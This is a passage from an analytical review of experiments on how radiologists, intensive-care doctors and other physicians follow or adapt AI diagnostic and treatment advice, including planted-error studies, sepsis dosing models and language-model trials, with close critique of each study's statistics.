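The main source of lost accuracy changes too. When 30% of the AI's advice is wrong, the inexperienced group loses 24 points on cases with wrong advice and 14 on cases with right advice. When 5% is wrong, it loses 4 points and 19 points respectively, so most of the remaining mistakes would occur when the AI was right and the radiologist gave a different answer.

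Radiologists would probably respond differently to a better AI. If it were rarely wrong, they might check its suggestions less and catch even fewer mistakes, but even if they caught none, their average accuracy would fall only from 77% to 76%. They might also accept more of its correct suggestions. If their accuracy with correct advice rose from 80% to 90%, their average accuracy would be about 86%. The 77% estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, unless the better AI's few mistakes fell on cases that radiologists also found hard.

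An average counts every mistake equally, though, and a missed cancer does far more harm than a rating of 3 instead of 2. Cancer is also much rarer in screening than abnormal images are in most experiments. Live screening results are the best check on how far the planted-error findings apply to screening. In MASAI, the Swedish trial, Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers and standard reading 73.8%, and that both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. If radiologists had followed large numbers of false alarms, AI-supported reading should have cleared a smaller share of the women without cancer.

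These results are consistent with the experiments, because radiologists may accept most of an AI's mistakes and still find more cancers if the AI is right often enough about cancers they would have missed. Sánchez treats the evidence that reliance harms performance as preliminary because it comes from single studies or weak designs.

### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

Radiologists might follow wrong advice from a respected colleague as readily as wrong advice from an AI. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do as AI say* with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray and a short history, with advice visible from the start. Human experts had written all the advice, but the investigators told half the participants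 that it came from an AI, CHEST-AI, and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson. They described both advisers as performing as well as experts.

The investigators randomly chose which two cases came with wrong advice for each participant, so case difficulty can't explain the results. With wrong advice, accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower among radiologists and 38 points lower among the other physicians. The gap was large for abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, which readers are known to miss.

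Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it about as often. The margin of error is wide enough that the label could still have changed radiologists' odds of a right answer by a factor of about two. Even so, the result is evidence against a particular tendency to over-rely on AI, because wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy under either label.

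The investigators scored any disagreement with wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician's alternative was also wrong. Their accuracy figure therefore measures whether participants accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice, and it probably overstates how well they diagnosed cases where the advice was wrong. Like Dratsch's experiment, the study had no group that worked without advice.

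Gaube and colleagues also argue that individuals differed widely in susceptibility, but two cases per person are too few to separate susceptibility from chance. Of the radiologists, 28% accepted both pieces of wrong advice and 28% rejected both, so they rejected wrong advice about half the time overall. If every radiologist had decided each case by coin toss, about 25% would have accepted both and 25% would have rejected both. The difference between the two specialties is more convincing, since the other physicians rejected wrong advice only about 38% of the time.

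The investigators suggest that clinicians might rely less on an AI if they saw its advice only on request. In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists had to request the advice. They did so for 84% of mammograms and were still right only 28% of the time when the advice was wrong. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice automatically, so having to request it may have reduced over-reliance a little, but it clearly didn't prevent it.

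### Can explanations protect clinicians?

If an AI shows why it reached its conclusion, a clinician may notice when its reasoning is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

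The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, a baseline that Dratsch's and Gaube's experiments lack. They then assessed three patients with a standard AI model and three with a systematically biased one. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an image-based explanation of each prediction.

| Condition | Change in accuracy from the baseline of 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
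| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

Without explanations, the harm from the biased model was almost four times the benefit from the standard model. If about a fifth of an AI's predictions were biased in this way and the rest were like the standard model's, the harm and benefit would cancel out.

Explanations reduced the harm by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have made it slightly worse or prevented more than half of it. The investigators conclude that such explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is a little stronger than the data support. However, even if explanations reduced the harm by 7.2 points, clinicians would still have done about 4 points worse than without the AI.

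Image-based explanations are usually heatmaps, like those in the radiographer study. If an AI mistakes a harmless lump for a cancer, its heatmap may well highlight the lump, where a radiologist would expect the highlighting to be. This makes the wrong conclusion look more reasonable. A heatmap is more likely to expose a mistake if the AI has relied on something plainly irrelevant, such as the edge of the image, and the clinician knows what that implies.

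Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also found no significant benefit from explanations. One group saw only the AI's suggestion, a second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open the heatmap and a chart of the features that supposedly influenced the AI. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of cases but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the chart would have helped. In a second part, videos about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both made no significant difference either.

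These null results may be weaker than they look. When the paper compares radiologists by their experience with AI, it reports average errors of only 0.05 and 0.06 of a BI-RADS category, although 36% of all ratings were wrong by at least one category. Ratings that were too high must therefore have cancelled out ratings that were too low. The investigators planted equal numbers of errors in each direction, so a radiologist who followed all of them could still have had an average error near zero. If the explanation groups were compared in the same way, the analysis could have missed a real benefit.

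Other studies suggest that explanations add little to the AI's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant.

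*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a more positive result. A heatmap alone did not make radiologists more accurate at judging suspicious breast lesions, but a heatmap combined with the AI's level of certainty improved accuracy by 2.8%. Certainty also had the most influence on whether they were willing to change a diagnosis. Showing certainty is useful if the AI tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. But a systematically biased model may report high certainty when it is wrong, and displaying that certainty would make over-reliance worse.

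Clinicians often like explanations. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists were more willing to adopt a simulated AI for staging lung cancer when it came with explanations, which they found useful for confirming or challenging its output. These opinions don't show that explanations would help them catch more errors. An explanation that makes people more willing to use an AI without helping them recognise its mistakes could increase over-reliance.

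### Do doctors learn from outcomes?

In most planted-error experiments, participants don't find out during the test that the advice was wrong. In practice, clinicians sometimes see what happens to their patients and might learn to distrust a bad system. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited through an online survey platform.

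The physicians imagined treating a rare, invented disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to the drug and the other half less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned immediately whether the patient recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

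| Measure | First experiment, "high" label | First experiment, "low" label | Second experiment, "high" label | Second experiment, "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who received the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug's effectiveness (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the "high" label and also thought it worked better for them. In the first experiment this would have harmed patients, because about five more of the 30 in the "low" group would have recovered if physicians had treated them as often as the "high" group.

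In that experiment, the physicians' choices made the labels look accurate. Because they treated more patients with the "high" label, about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the "low" group. A physician who looked only at recovery rates would have concluded that the AI was right. To detect the mistake, she had to compare recovery among only the treated patients in each group. On average she had about 27 in the "high" group and 17 in the "low" group, too few to rule out a moderate real difference.

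This can't explain the second experiment, in which about 70% of both groups recovered whatever the physicians did, yet the physicians' ratings for the two groups still differed by 20 points. The investigators suggest that people give a treatment mainly where they expect it to work, so they seldom see what happens without it. Consistent with this, physicians who treated more patients with the "low" label also tended to rate the drug as more effective for them.

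The evidence that physicians believed in a useless drug is weaker than the evidence for an effect of the labels. The investigators defined effectiveness as the difference between treated and untreated patients. Physicians who understood the question as "how many of the treated patients recovered?" would have answered 70 in both experiments, and the average ratings for the "high" group were 69.5 and 67.6. But that misunderstanding would not explain why physicians rated the "low" group lower.

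Neither experiment had a group that saw the same labels without any mention of AI. The team had run similar experiments in 2025 with members of the public, without attributing the labels to an AI, and found the same pattern. The physicians' attitudes to AI, measured only in the first experiment, did not significantly affect how often they gave the drug. As in Gaube's chest X-ray study, the physicians may have been responding to an authoritative statement, regardless of its source.

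### Over-reliance and reasonable deference

A radiologist can be right to follow an AI that is sometimes wrong. Suppose she is 80% sure that a mammogram is normal, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an AI calls it abnormal. If the AI is right 70% of the time on both normal and abnormal images and errs independently of her, she should divide her odds by 70 ÷ 30. This leaves odds of about 1.7 to 1 that the mammogram is normal, so she should keep her answer. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she should divide her odds by 9. This leaves odds of more than 2 to 1 that the mammogram is abnormal, so she should switch, even though this will sometimes mean accepting wrong advice.

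Each of those cases counts as over-reliance, so a high rate of over-reliance in a planted-error experiment does not prove bias. Dratsch's radiologists had seen the AI give ten right suggestions in a row, and Gaube's had read that their adviser was as good as an expert. Both groups were reasonable to give the advice considerable weight.

Many of the radiologists would have scored higher overall if they had deferred to the AI more. Always following it would have given a score of 70% on Dratsch's 40 test mammograms, compared with 62% for the inexperienced group and 64% for the moderately experienced group. Rezazade Mehrizi's radiologists would have scored 73% instead of 64% by always following the AI. When they disagreed with it, they were right only 30% of the time. The radiologists needed to accept more right advice as well as reject more wrong advice, and a general warning to be sceptical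 would have helped only with rejecting wrong advice.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate bias from sensible deference, because the physicians in their study knew nothing about the disease and doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The researchers argue, however, that the recovery rates should at least have changed the physicians' opinion of the drug. That is fair, but they did not calculate how much a rational physician would have changed her opinion after seeing 60 patients.

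Several different processes can lead a clinician to accept wrong advice, and each calls for a different test.

| Process | What the clinician does | A comparison that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Neglects contradicting information because a machine made the recommendation | Attribute identical advice to a machine or to an equally accurate colleague |
| Anchoring | Stays close to the first answer they see, whatever its source | Show a suggestion that the clinician knows to be random |
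| Confirmation bias | Looks for evidence that fits the advice and overlooks the rest | Record where clinicians look, or control which evidence they see |
| Reasonable deference | Follows the advice because the adviser is usually right | Vary the adviser's accuracy, tell clinicians what it is, and compare their answers with a Bayesian benchmark |

Gaube's experiment used the first of these comparisons. Gaube and colleagues suggest that anchoring and confirmation bias may explain their results, but physicians who deferred sensibly to an expert would have behaved much the same way. The physicians were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, which suggests that some noticed a conflict between the advice and the X-ray.

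Eye-tracking can show whether people search less carefully. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* that median sensitivity in one experiment fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer. The radiologists also spent less time looking at those cancers. This resembles the omission errors Skitka's students made. The radiologists may still have been reasonable, since looking less closely at areas that a reliable AI has cleared can be a sensible use of time.

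To separate bias from deference, an investigator could tell some radiologists that the AI is right 70% of the time and others that it is right 95% of the time, and make both statements true. Radiologists who defer for good reasons should follow the better AI more often, and should follow either AI less often when the image clearly contradicts its advice. If they follow both equally, or move towards a suggestion they know is random, deference can't be the whole explanation. The investigator would also need unaided readings of the same images, and would have to choose at random which images get wrong advice, as Gaube's team did.

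## Sepsis treatment: advice that is adapted rather than accepted or refused

Investigators can plant wrong advice in an experiment only if they know the right answer. Sepsis treatment often has no agreed right answer, and doctors decide how much of a treatment to give as well as whether to give it. A doctor who intends to give a litre of fluid, sees that an AI recommends none and gives half a litre has neither accepted the advice nor refused it. Switch rates, RAIR and RSR can't represent her decision because they classify advice only as accepted or refused.

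In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure may fall dangerously low. Doctors can raise it by running fluid into a vein or by giving vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that narrow the blood vessels. Later they may give diuretics to remove surplus fluid. According to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), it is unclear whether to start vasopressors early or try fluid first. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, and heart failure or kidney injury may limit the use of both treatments.

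### How a model learns doses from past records

The best-known model for this decision is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its developers divided the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients with sepsis into four-hour blocks. A clustering algorithm then grouped blocks with similar patient measurements into 750 states. Each state has 25 possible actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The model uses the records to estimate how likely patients were to survive after each action, taking later treatment into account, and recommends the action with the highest estimate.

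Doctors give the most vasopressor to the sickest patients, who die more often whatever the treatment. If the records omit some of what the doctors saw at the bedside, a model trained on them may make the drug look more harmful than it is.

Testing the model is also difficult, because the doctors in the records weren't following its advice. Investigators commonly use weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the model would have recommended. For each block of a patient's stay, they calculate:

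> probability of the recorded treatment under the model's policy ÷ probability of that treatment under the doctors' policy

They then multiply these ratios together. Suppose there are 12 possible treatments, and the test assigns the model a 90% probability of choosing its own recommendation and splits the other 10% equally among the rest. If doctors chose the recorded treatment half the time, a block that matches the recommendation multiplies the patient's weight by 1.8, and a block that doesn't match multiplies it by about 0.018. One mismatch makes a patient's weight 99 times smaller than a match would, so over long stays a few patients can dominate the result.

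### Dose changes among 86 doctors

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested how the AI Clinician's advice affects the doses doctors prescribe. Eighty-six intensive-care doctors prescribed the next hour's fluid and vasopressor for patients described on a screen. After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 patients, split across four conditions: no advice, a chart of the doses that doctors in the records had given to patients in the same state (peer advice), the AI's suggested doses, and the AI's suggested doses with an explanation.

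The doctors did not give a first answer. The investigators instead compared the doses that different doctors gave the same patient under different conditions.

| Information shown | Average difference in fluid from no advice (mL per hour) | Average difference in vasopressor from no advice (micrograms per kg per minute) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer advice | 70 | 0.04 | Neither |
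| AI advice | 90 | 0.05 | Both |
| AI advice with explanation | 85 | 0.05 | Both |

These differences ignore direction, so they would be above zero even if advice had no effect, because any two groups of doctors will prescribe slightly different doses. The 70 mL for peer advice was compatible with no effect. The figures for AI advice therefore probably overstate how far it moved the doctors, and they don't show whether the doctors moved towards its dose.

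Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced doctors more than peers did. But their tests compared each kind of advice only with no advice, not with the other kind. The peer chart also showed typical doses, which many doctors would have chosen anyway. The explanation made no appreciable difference. It listed the five measurements that best fitted the patient's state, which explains why the model put the patient in that state but not why the dose was a good one.

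Advice of any kind made doctors' doses vary more when the recommended dose was higher than usual, and less when it was lower. If every doctor had moved the same fraction of the way to the recommendation, their doses would have become more alike in both cases. The increase in variation after high recommendations suggests that some doctors moved a long way and others hardly at all. Low recommendations may not have had this effect because doses cannot go below zero. A hospital that hopes AI will standardise treatment could therefore find that treatment varies more for some patients.

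The doctors' attitudes to AI explained less than 1% of the variation in how close their doses were to the AI's. Experience explained almost none of it for fluid and about 0.7% for vasopressors, where more experienced doctors chose doses slightly closer to the AI's. The paper calls this last result non-significant, although its p-value of 0.047 is below the usual 0.05 threshold. The p-value is probably too low, because it is consistent with an analysis that treated about 516 answers from only 86 doctors as independent. The closeness of the doses, like an agreement rate, doesn't show whether the advice changed the doctor's mind.

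### Taking part of a recommendation

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients on a screen, with AI for all but the first. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from newer records and chose patients for whom its recommendation differed from what doctors had most often done.

Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout. Three either took a whole recommendation or none of it, and two took at least part of every recommendation. The other twelve chose parts to follow, change or postpone, which the investigators call negotiating. One agreed with a small dose of vasopressor but would first have tried fluid for a couple of hours. Others rejected the amounts. A clinician compared one of the model's fluid levels, 75 mL over four hours, to "sprinkling water on her".

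The clinicians' decisions fully matched the AI's in about 42% of cases when they saw its advice and 33% when they did not. Their agreement with the majority choice of senior doctors working without AI fell from 63% without the advice to 50% with it. Only six of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from that majority fully matched the AI's, which suggests that the advice may have changed clinicians' decisions without leading them to follow it. The evidence is weak, because the differences were not statistically significant. The 63% is also inflated, because it includes the decisions used to define the majority.

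### A model whose advantage shrank in complex cases

The think-aloud study did not measure whether negotiated decisions were better. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this with a newer model. For each patient, the model finds the 100 most similar moments in other patients' records, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest in-hospital death rate. There are 12 possible treatments, so some groups may be small. If a treatment's true death rate is 15% and only five of the 100 received it, there is a 44% chance that none of them died, which would make the treatment look perfectly safe.

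The investigators first tested the model on the records of 6,928 patients, using weighted importance sampling. They gave 15 points for survival and −15 for death, with small adjustments for changes in severity of illness. Treatment that followed the AI's advice scored 2.97 points more than the doctors' treatment (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). They then looked separately at patients who met any of four definitions of a complex case.

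| Definition of a complex case | Patients | AI's score minus the doctors' (95% confidence interval) | Advantage significantly smaller than in other cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe illness on a standard scale | 1,819 | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | No |
| Abnormal measurements in at least five body systems | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | Yes |
| At least four plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | No |
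| Plausible treatments that differ widely | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | Yes |

The paper describes this as underperformance in complex cases. Its evidence is that the AI's advantage was smaller in two of the four groups than among other patients. The AI did not do significantly worse than the doctors in any of the four.

### The treatment grid and the expert panel

For the experiment, the investigators wrote six complex cases based on real patients and recruited 228 critical care physicians in the United States, mostly from university hospitals. Each physician treated at least four of the cases and could choose to treat the other two. The physicians saw AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case, and they did not record their own plan before seeing it.

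The physicians chose from a grid of treatments with fluid along one side and vasopressors along the other. Each case also had a few conditional plans, such as giving some fluid and adding a vasopressor if the fluid didn't work. In this imaginary case, the numbers are ratings from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), and the AI recommends up to a litre of fluid with no vasopressor.

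| | Diuretic | No fluid | Up to 1 litre | More than 1 litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor | 1 | 2 | 4 (recommended) | 3 |
| One vasopressor | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Several vasopressors | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The investigators classed a choice as "mentioned" if the AI had listed it, "adjacent" if it was one step away in a single direction, and "other" if it was neither. In the imaginary case, the three adjacent plans have ratings of 2, 3 and 7, so a plan close to the advice isn't necessarily good. The steps also differ in clinical importance. Starting a vasopressor is a bigger decision than giving slightly more than a litre of fluid instead of slightly less.

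In the real experiment, five physicians with 15 to 22 years of intensive-care experience rated all 88 combinations of case and treatment without seeing the AI's output. When their ratings differed by more than three points, as happened for 28 combinations, they discussed the treatment and agreed on a score. For the rest, the investigators took the median. The investigators defined the "optimal" choices for each case as those with the highest score, which gave between one and four per case.

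This definition loses some information. In the imaginary case, a plan rated 5 counts as a failure, just like one rated 1. In one of the real cases, the best available score was only 5, so a treatment the panel thought somewhat likely to help counted as optimal.

### Did the physicians improve weak advice?

The investigators randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice. "Recommended Treatment" gave the treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death. "Options to Consider" listed two or three low-risk treatments, and "Options to Avoid" listed one to three high-risk ones.

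| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice (simulated) | Odds ratio against unaided decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 |

No form of advice made decisions significantly better or worse than unaided ones. The single recommendation came closest to a significant effect, with a p-value of 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons. In the preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point scale, its odds ratio was only 1.22 (0.89 to 1.67). A supplementary analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice showed a significant benefit for choices that were at least "good enough". But unaided physicians had no advice to adjust for, and a hospital using the system would receive bad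 recommendations as well as good ones.

Physicians who saw the advice chose optimally 56.3% of the time. Unaided physicians did so 47.1% of the time, and always following the advice would have been optimal only 31.8% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues cite the 24.5-point gap between the first and last figures as evidence that physicians overcame poor advice, but physicians could have achieved about 15 of those points on their own. The advice can be responsible for only the other 9, and chance could explain those.

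The 31.8% is less certain than it looks. The other results imply that the single recommendation was optimal in two of the six cases. If it had been optimal in one more, always following the advice would have scored about 50%.

The recommendations still influenced the physicians, who chose the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, a difference much too large to be chance. It is harder to tell whether they adapted bad recommendations or whether some accepted them while the rest ignored them.

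When the recommendation was poor, unaided physicians chose a plan adjacent to it 25.5% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who saw it. If physicians had only accepted the recommendation or kept their own plan, that share would have stayed the same or fallen. The rise is therefore the best evidence that they adapted the advice, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

The paper also reports a highly significant difference between the changes under good and poor advice. Much of this difference comes from the cases with good advice, where adjacent choices fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. Such a fall would occur if physicians simply accepted good recommendations without adapting them.

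The paper also argues that, when the advice was poor, adjacent choices were far more likely to be optimal than "other" choices. This difference depends on where the best treatments lay on the grid. In the imaginary case, the treatment rated 7 is next to the recommendation, so a physician who chose it without seeing any advice would also have made an adjacent, optimal choice.

In one case, a previously healthy 63-year-old woman had a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. Physicians who saw the single recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than unaided physicians to choose to add a vasopressor only if fluid failed. The AI could not have recommended that plan, because none of its 12 treatments was conditional. These physicians seem to have adapted the AI's advice, although the investigators examined individual cases only after finding the overall result.

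The physicians' comments add little. Seven of the 158 who left comments wrote that the AI had made them think harder or reassess the patient, and five of the seven had seen a single recommendation. One felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision. Feeling watched could make physicians more careful without giving them a better treatment to consider.

### What a first answer would have added

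A sequential protocol would have distinguished between these explanations by letting investigators follow each physician across the grid. Four imaginary physicians treating the imaginary patient illustrate what the investigators might have seen. Distance is the number of steps from the recommended treatment.

| Physician | First plan | Final plan | Distance from the advice | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
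| A | Up to 1 litre, one vasopressor | The same | 1, then 1 | 7, then 7 |
| B | More than 1 litre, several vasopressors | Up to 1 litre, one vasopressor | 3, then 1 | 3, then 7 |
| C | Up to 1 litre, no vasopressor | Up to 1 litre, one vasopressor | 0, then 1 | 4, then 7 |
| D | Up to 1 litre, one vasopressor | Up to 1 litre, no vasopressor | 1, then 0 | 7, then 4 |

A kept her own judgement, B moved part of the way towards the advice, and C started with the same plan as the AI but then reconsidered. All three made an adjacent choice with the highest rating, so they look identical unless we know their first plans. An agreement rate would count only D as a success, although D is the only one whose decision got worse.

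*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) did record physicians' initial decisions. In the study, 38 intensive-care physicians each examined six simulated patients in a mock ward with a mannequin, monitors and a nurse played by a researcher. For each patient, they prescribed fluid and vasopressor, saw what they believed was an AI's recommendation, and prescribed again. The investigators had written the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe, with extreme doses that most specialists would consider inappropriate.

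The physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of the 228 trials. Some of these changes may have been second thoughts rather than responses to the advice. The study can't rule this out because no physician prescribed twice without advice. The investigators also asked whether the physicians would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract reports 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion.

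Unsafe advice also made physicians want a second opinion more often, in 57% of trials compared with 40% before they had seen any advice. The physicians it influenced most tended to be the ones who asked for help. In a real ward, a senior colleague might then have corrected the dose, so a study that recorded only the first physician's prescription would overstate the harm.

### A single recommendation or a choice of options

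In the grid experiment, physicians given a single recommendation chose optimally more often than those given Options to Avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12), but not significantly more often than those given Options to Consider. This was the only significant difference in decision quality between any of the groups, and it ran against the investigators' expectation that less prescriptive advice would leave physicians freer to use their own judgement.

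When Options to Consider listed poor treatments, physicians chose one of them 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for unaided physicians. Some physicians found it frustrating to see opposing treatments recommended with similar confidence. Options to Avoid had little effect when it listed bad treatments, because few physicians would have chosen them anyway. When it listed good treatments, the share of physicians who chose them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

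*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) found an advantage for less prescriptive advice. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and chose whether to send medical help or the police. A deliberately biased AI was more likely to suggest the police if the man was African-American or Muslim. It recommended an action to some participants and only flagged a risk of violence to others.

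Without AI, the clinicians showed no detectable bias. With biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and the effect for Muslim men was similar. With biased flags, neither difference was significant. The clinicians largely ignored the biased flags but still followed unbiased ones to some extent.

The results of the two experiments are compatible. Clinicians in the crisis experiment were unbiased to begin with, so advice that influenced them less also did less harm. The sepsis physicians chose optimally less than half the time without help, so they had more to gain from being influenced. The crisis experiment also offered only two actions, so clinicians could not adapt a recommendation. Options to Avoid still gave physicians advice about what not to do, so it was not much like a flag.

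### Distance, quality and the limits of expert panels

Physicians who saw a single recommendation departed from it in 73% of decisions. Always following it would have produced fewer optimal choices than unaided physicians made, so a study that counted every departure as a failure would overstate how much they under-used the AI. When a treatment has several parts or degrees, investigators need to record both how far the final choice is from the advice and how good that choice is. They also need to record fluid and vasopressor decisions separately, because the physicians tended to accept the AI's fluid plan and adjust its vasopressor plan.

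To judge how persuasive advice was, investigators need to know how far it was from the physician's first answer as well as how much the answer changed. In the mock ward, physicians changed their vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the final doses of 19 of the same physicians differed from the advice by an average of 0.30 when it was unsafe and 0.04 when it was safe. If the physicians moved towards the advice, they covered roughly a fifth of the distance in both conditions, so the larger change after unsafe advice does not mean that it was more persuasive. Festor and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in the weight of advice, which measures this fraction for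 each decision.

Judging the quality of a choice is harder. An expert panel can use details that a model lacks, such as how the patient looks, and its ratings don't depend on whether one patient happened to survive. But the panel and the participants have similar training and may share mistaken habits. The AI learns from which patients survived, so it might find a treatment that works better than current practice. The panel could then score the better answer as wrong, as could happen with the majority diagnoses in the radiographer study. To find out who was right, investigators would have to test the treatment in a trial and count how many patients survived.

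## Language models as advisers: who answers first and what is exchanged

The sepsis physicians could adapt a recommendation but could not ask the AI about it. A clinician who consults a language model chooses which facts to type in and what to ask, and the answer depends on both. If she mentions that a breathless patient has swollen ankles and asks whether this could be heart failure, she may get a different answer than if she pasted in the whole record and asked for a diagnosis. She can then object or add a blood result and get another answer.

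Measures of reliance compare the user's decision with the advice, but in a conversation it may be hard to say what the advice was. Two doctors with the same patient can get different advice because they asked different questions. Even if they type exactly the same thing, the advice can differ, because a language model's output is usually partly random.

The advice may also be a list. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which an AI listed possible diagnoses. Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and the top one in 60.9%. An investigator could report either figure as the agreement rate, but neither measures the AI's accuracy, because the clinicians had access to the list when they chose.

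### The first trials

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the GPT-4 trial, which tested 50 physicians in late 2023, according to HCPLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy*. Physicians in the GPT-4 group could also use their ordinary reference sources. They scored 76%, and physicians without the model scored 74%. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a modest benefit remains possible. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

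One proposed explanation was that the physicians lacked practice in writing prompts, the text that a user gives a language model. Later investigators therefore trained users or changed how users worked with the model. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 physicians who had all received AI training. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) report that the physicians in that trial who had a language model scored 71.4% and those without one 42.6%. Because both groups had the training, the trial can't show how much the training contributed.

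The task may matter too. In a 2025 trial about managing patients' care rather than diagnosing them, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 6.5%, according to *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026).

### AI as first or second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reused the written cases and scoring system of the 2024 trial to test whether it matters if the physician or the AI answers first. They customised GPT-4 with a system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every conversation) rather than retraining it. Between December 2024 and January 2025, seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, each worked through up to six cases in an hour.

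In the first-opinion arm, 27 physicians pasted each case into the system and could see its diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the second-opinion arm, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed or Google, then pasted in the case and their answers. The system prompt instructed the model to analyse the case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise both. The physicians could discuss the result with the model before keeping or revising their answers.

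Two doctors scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from. The scale covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

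The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, apparently because it uses the median. That score is based on only 30 responses and did not differ significantly from the scores of physicians who used the AI.

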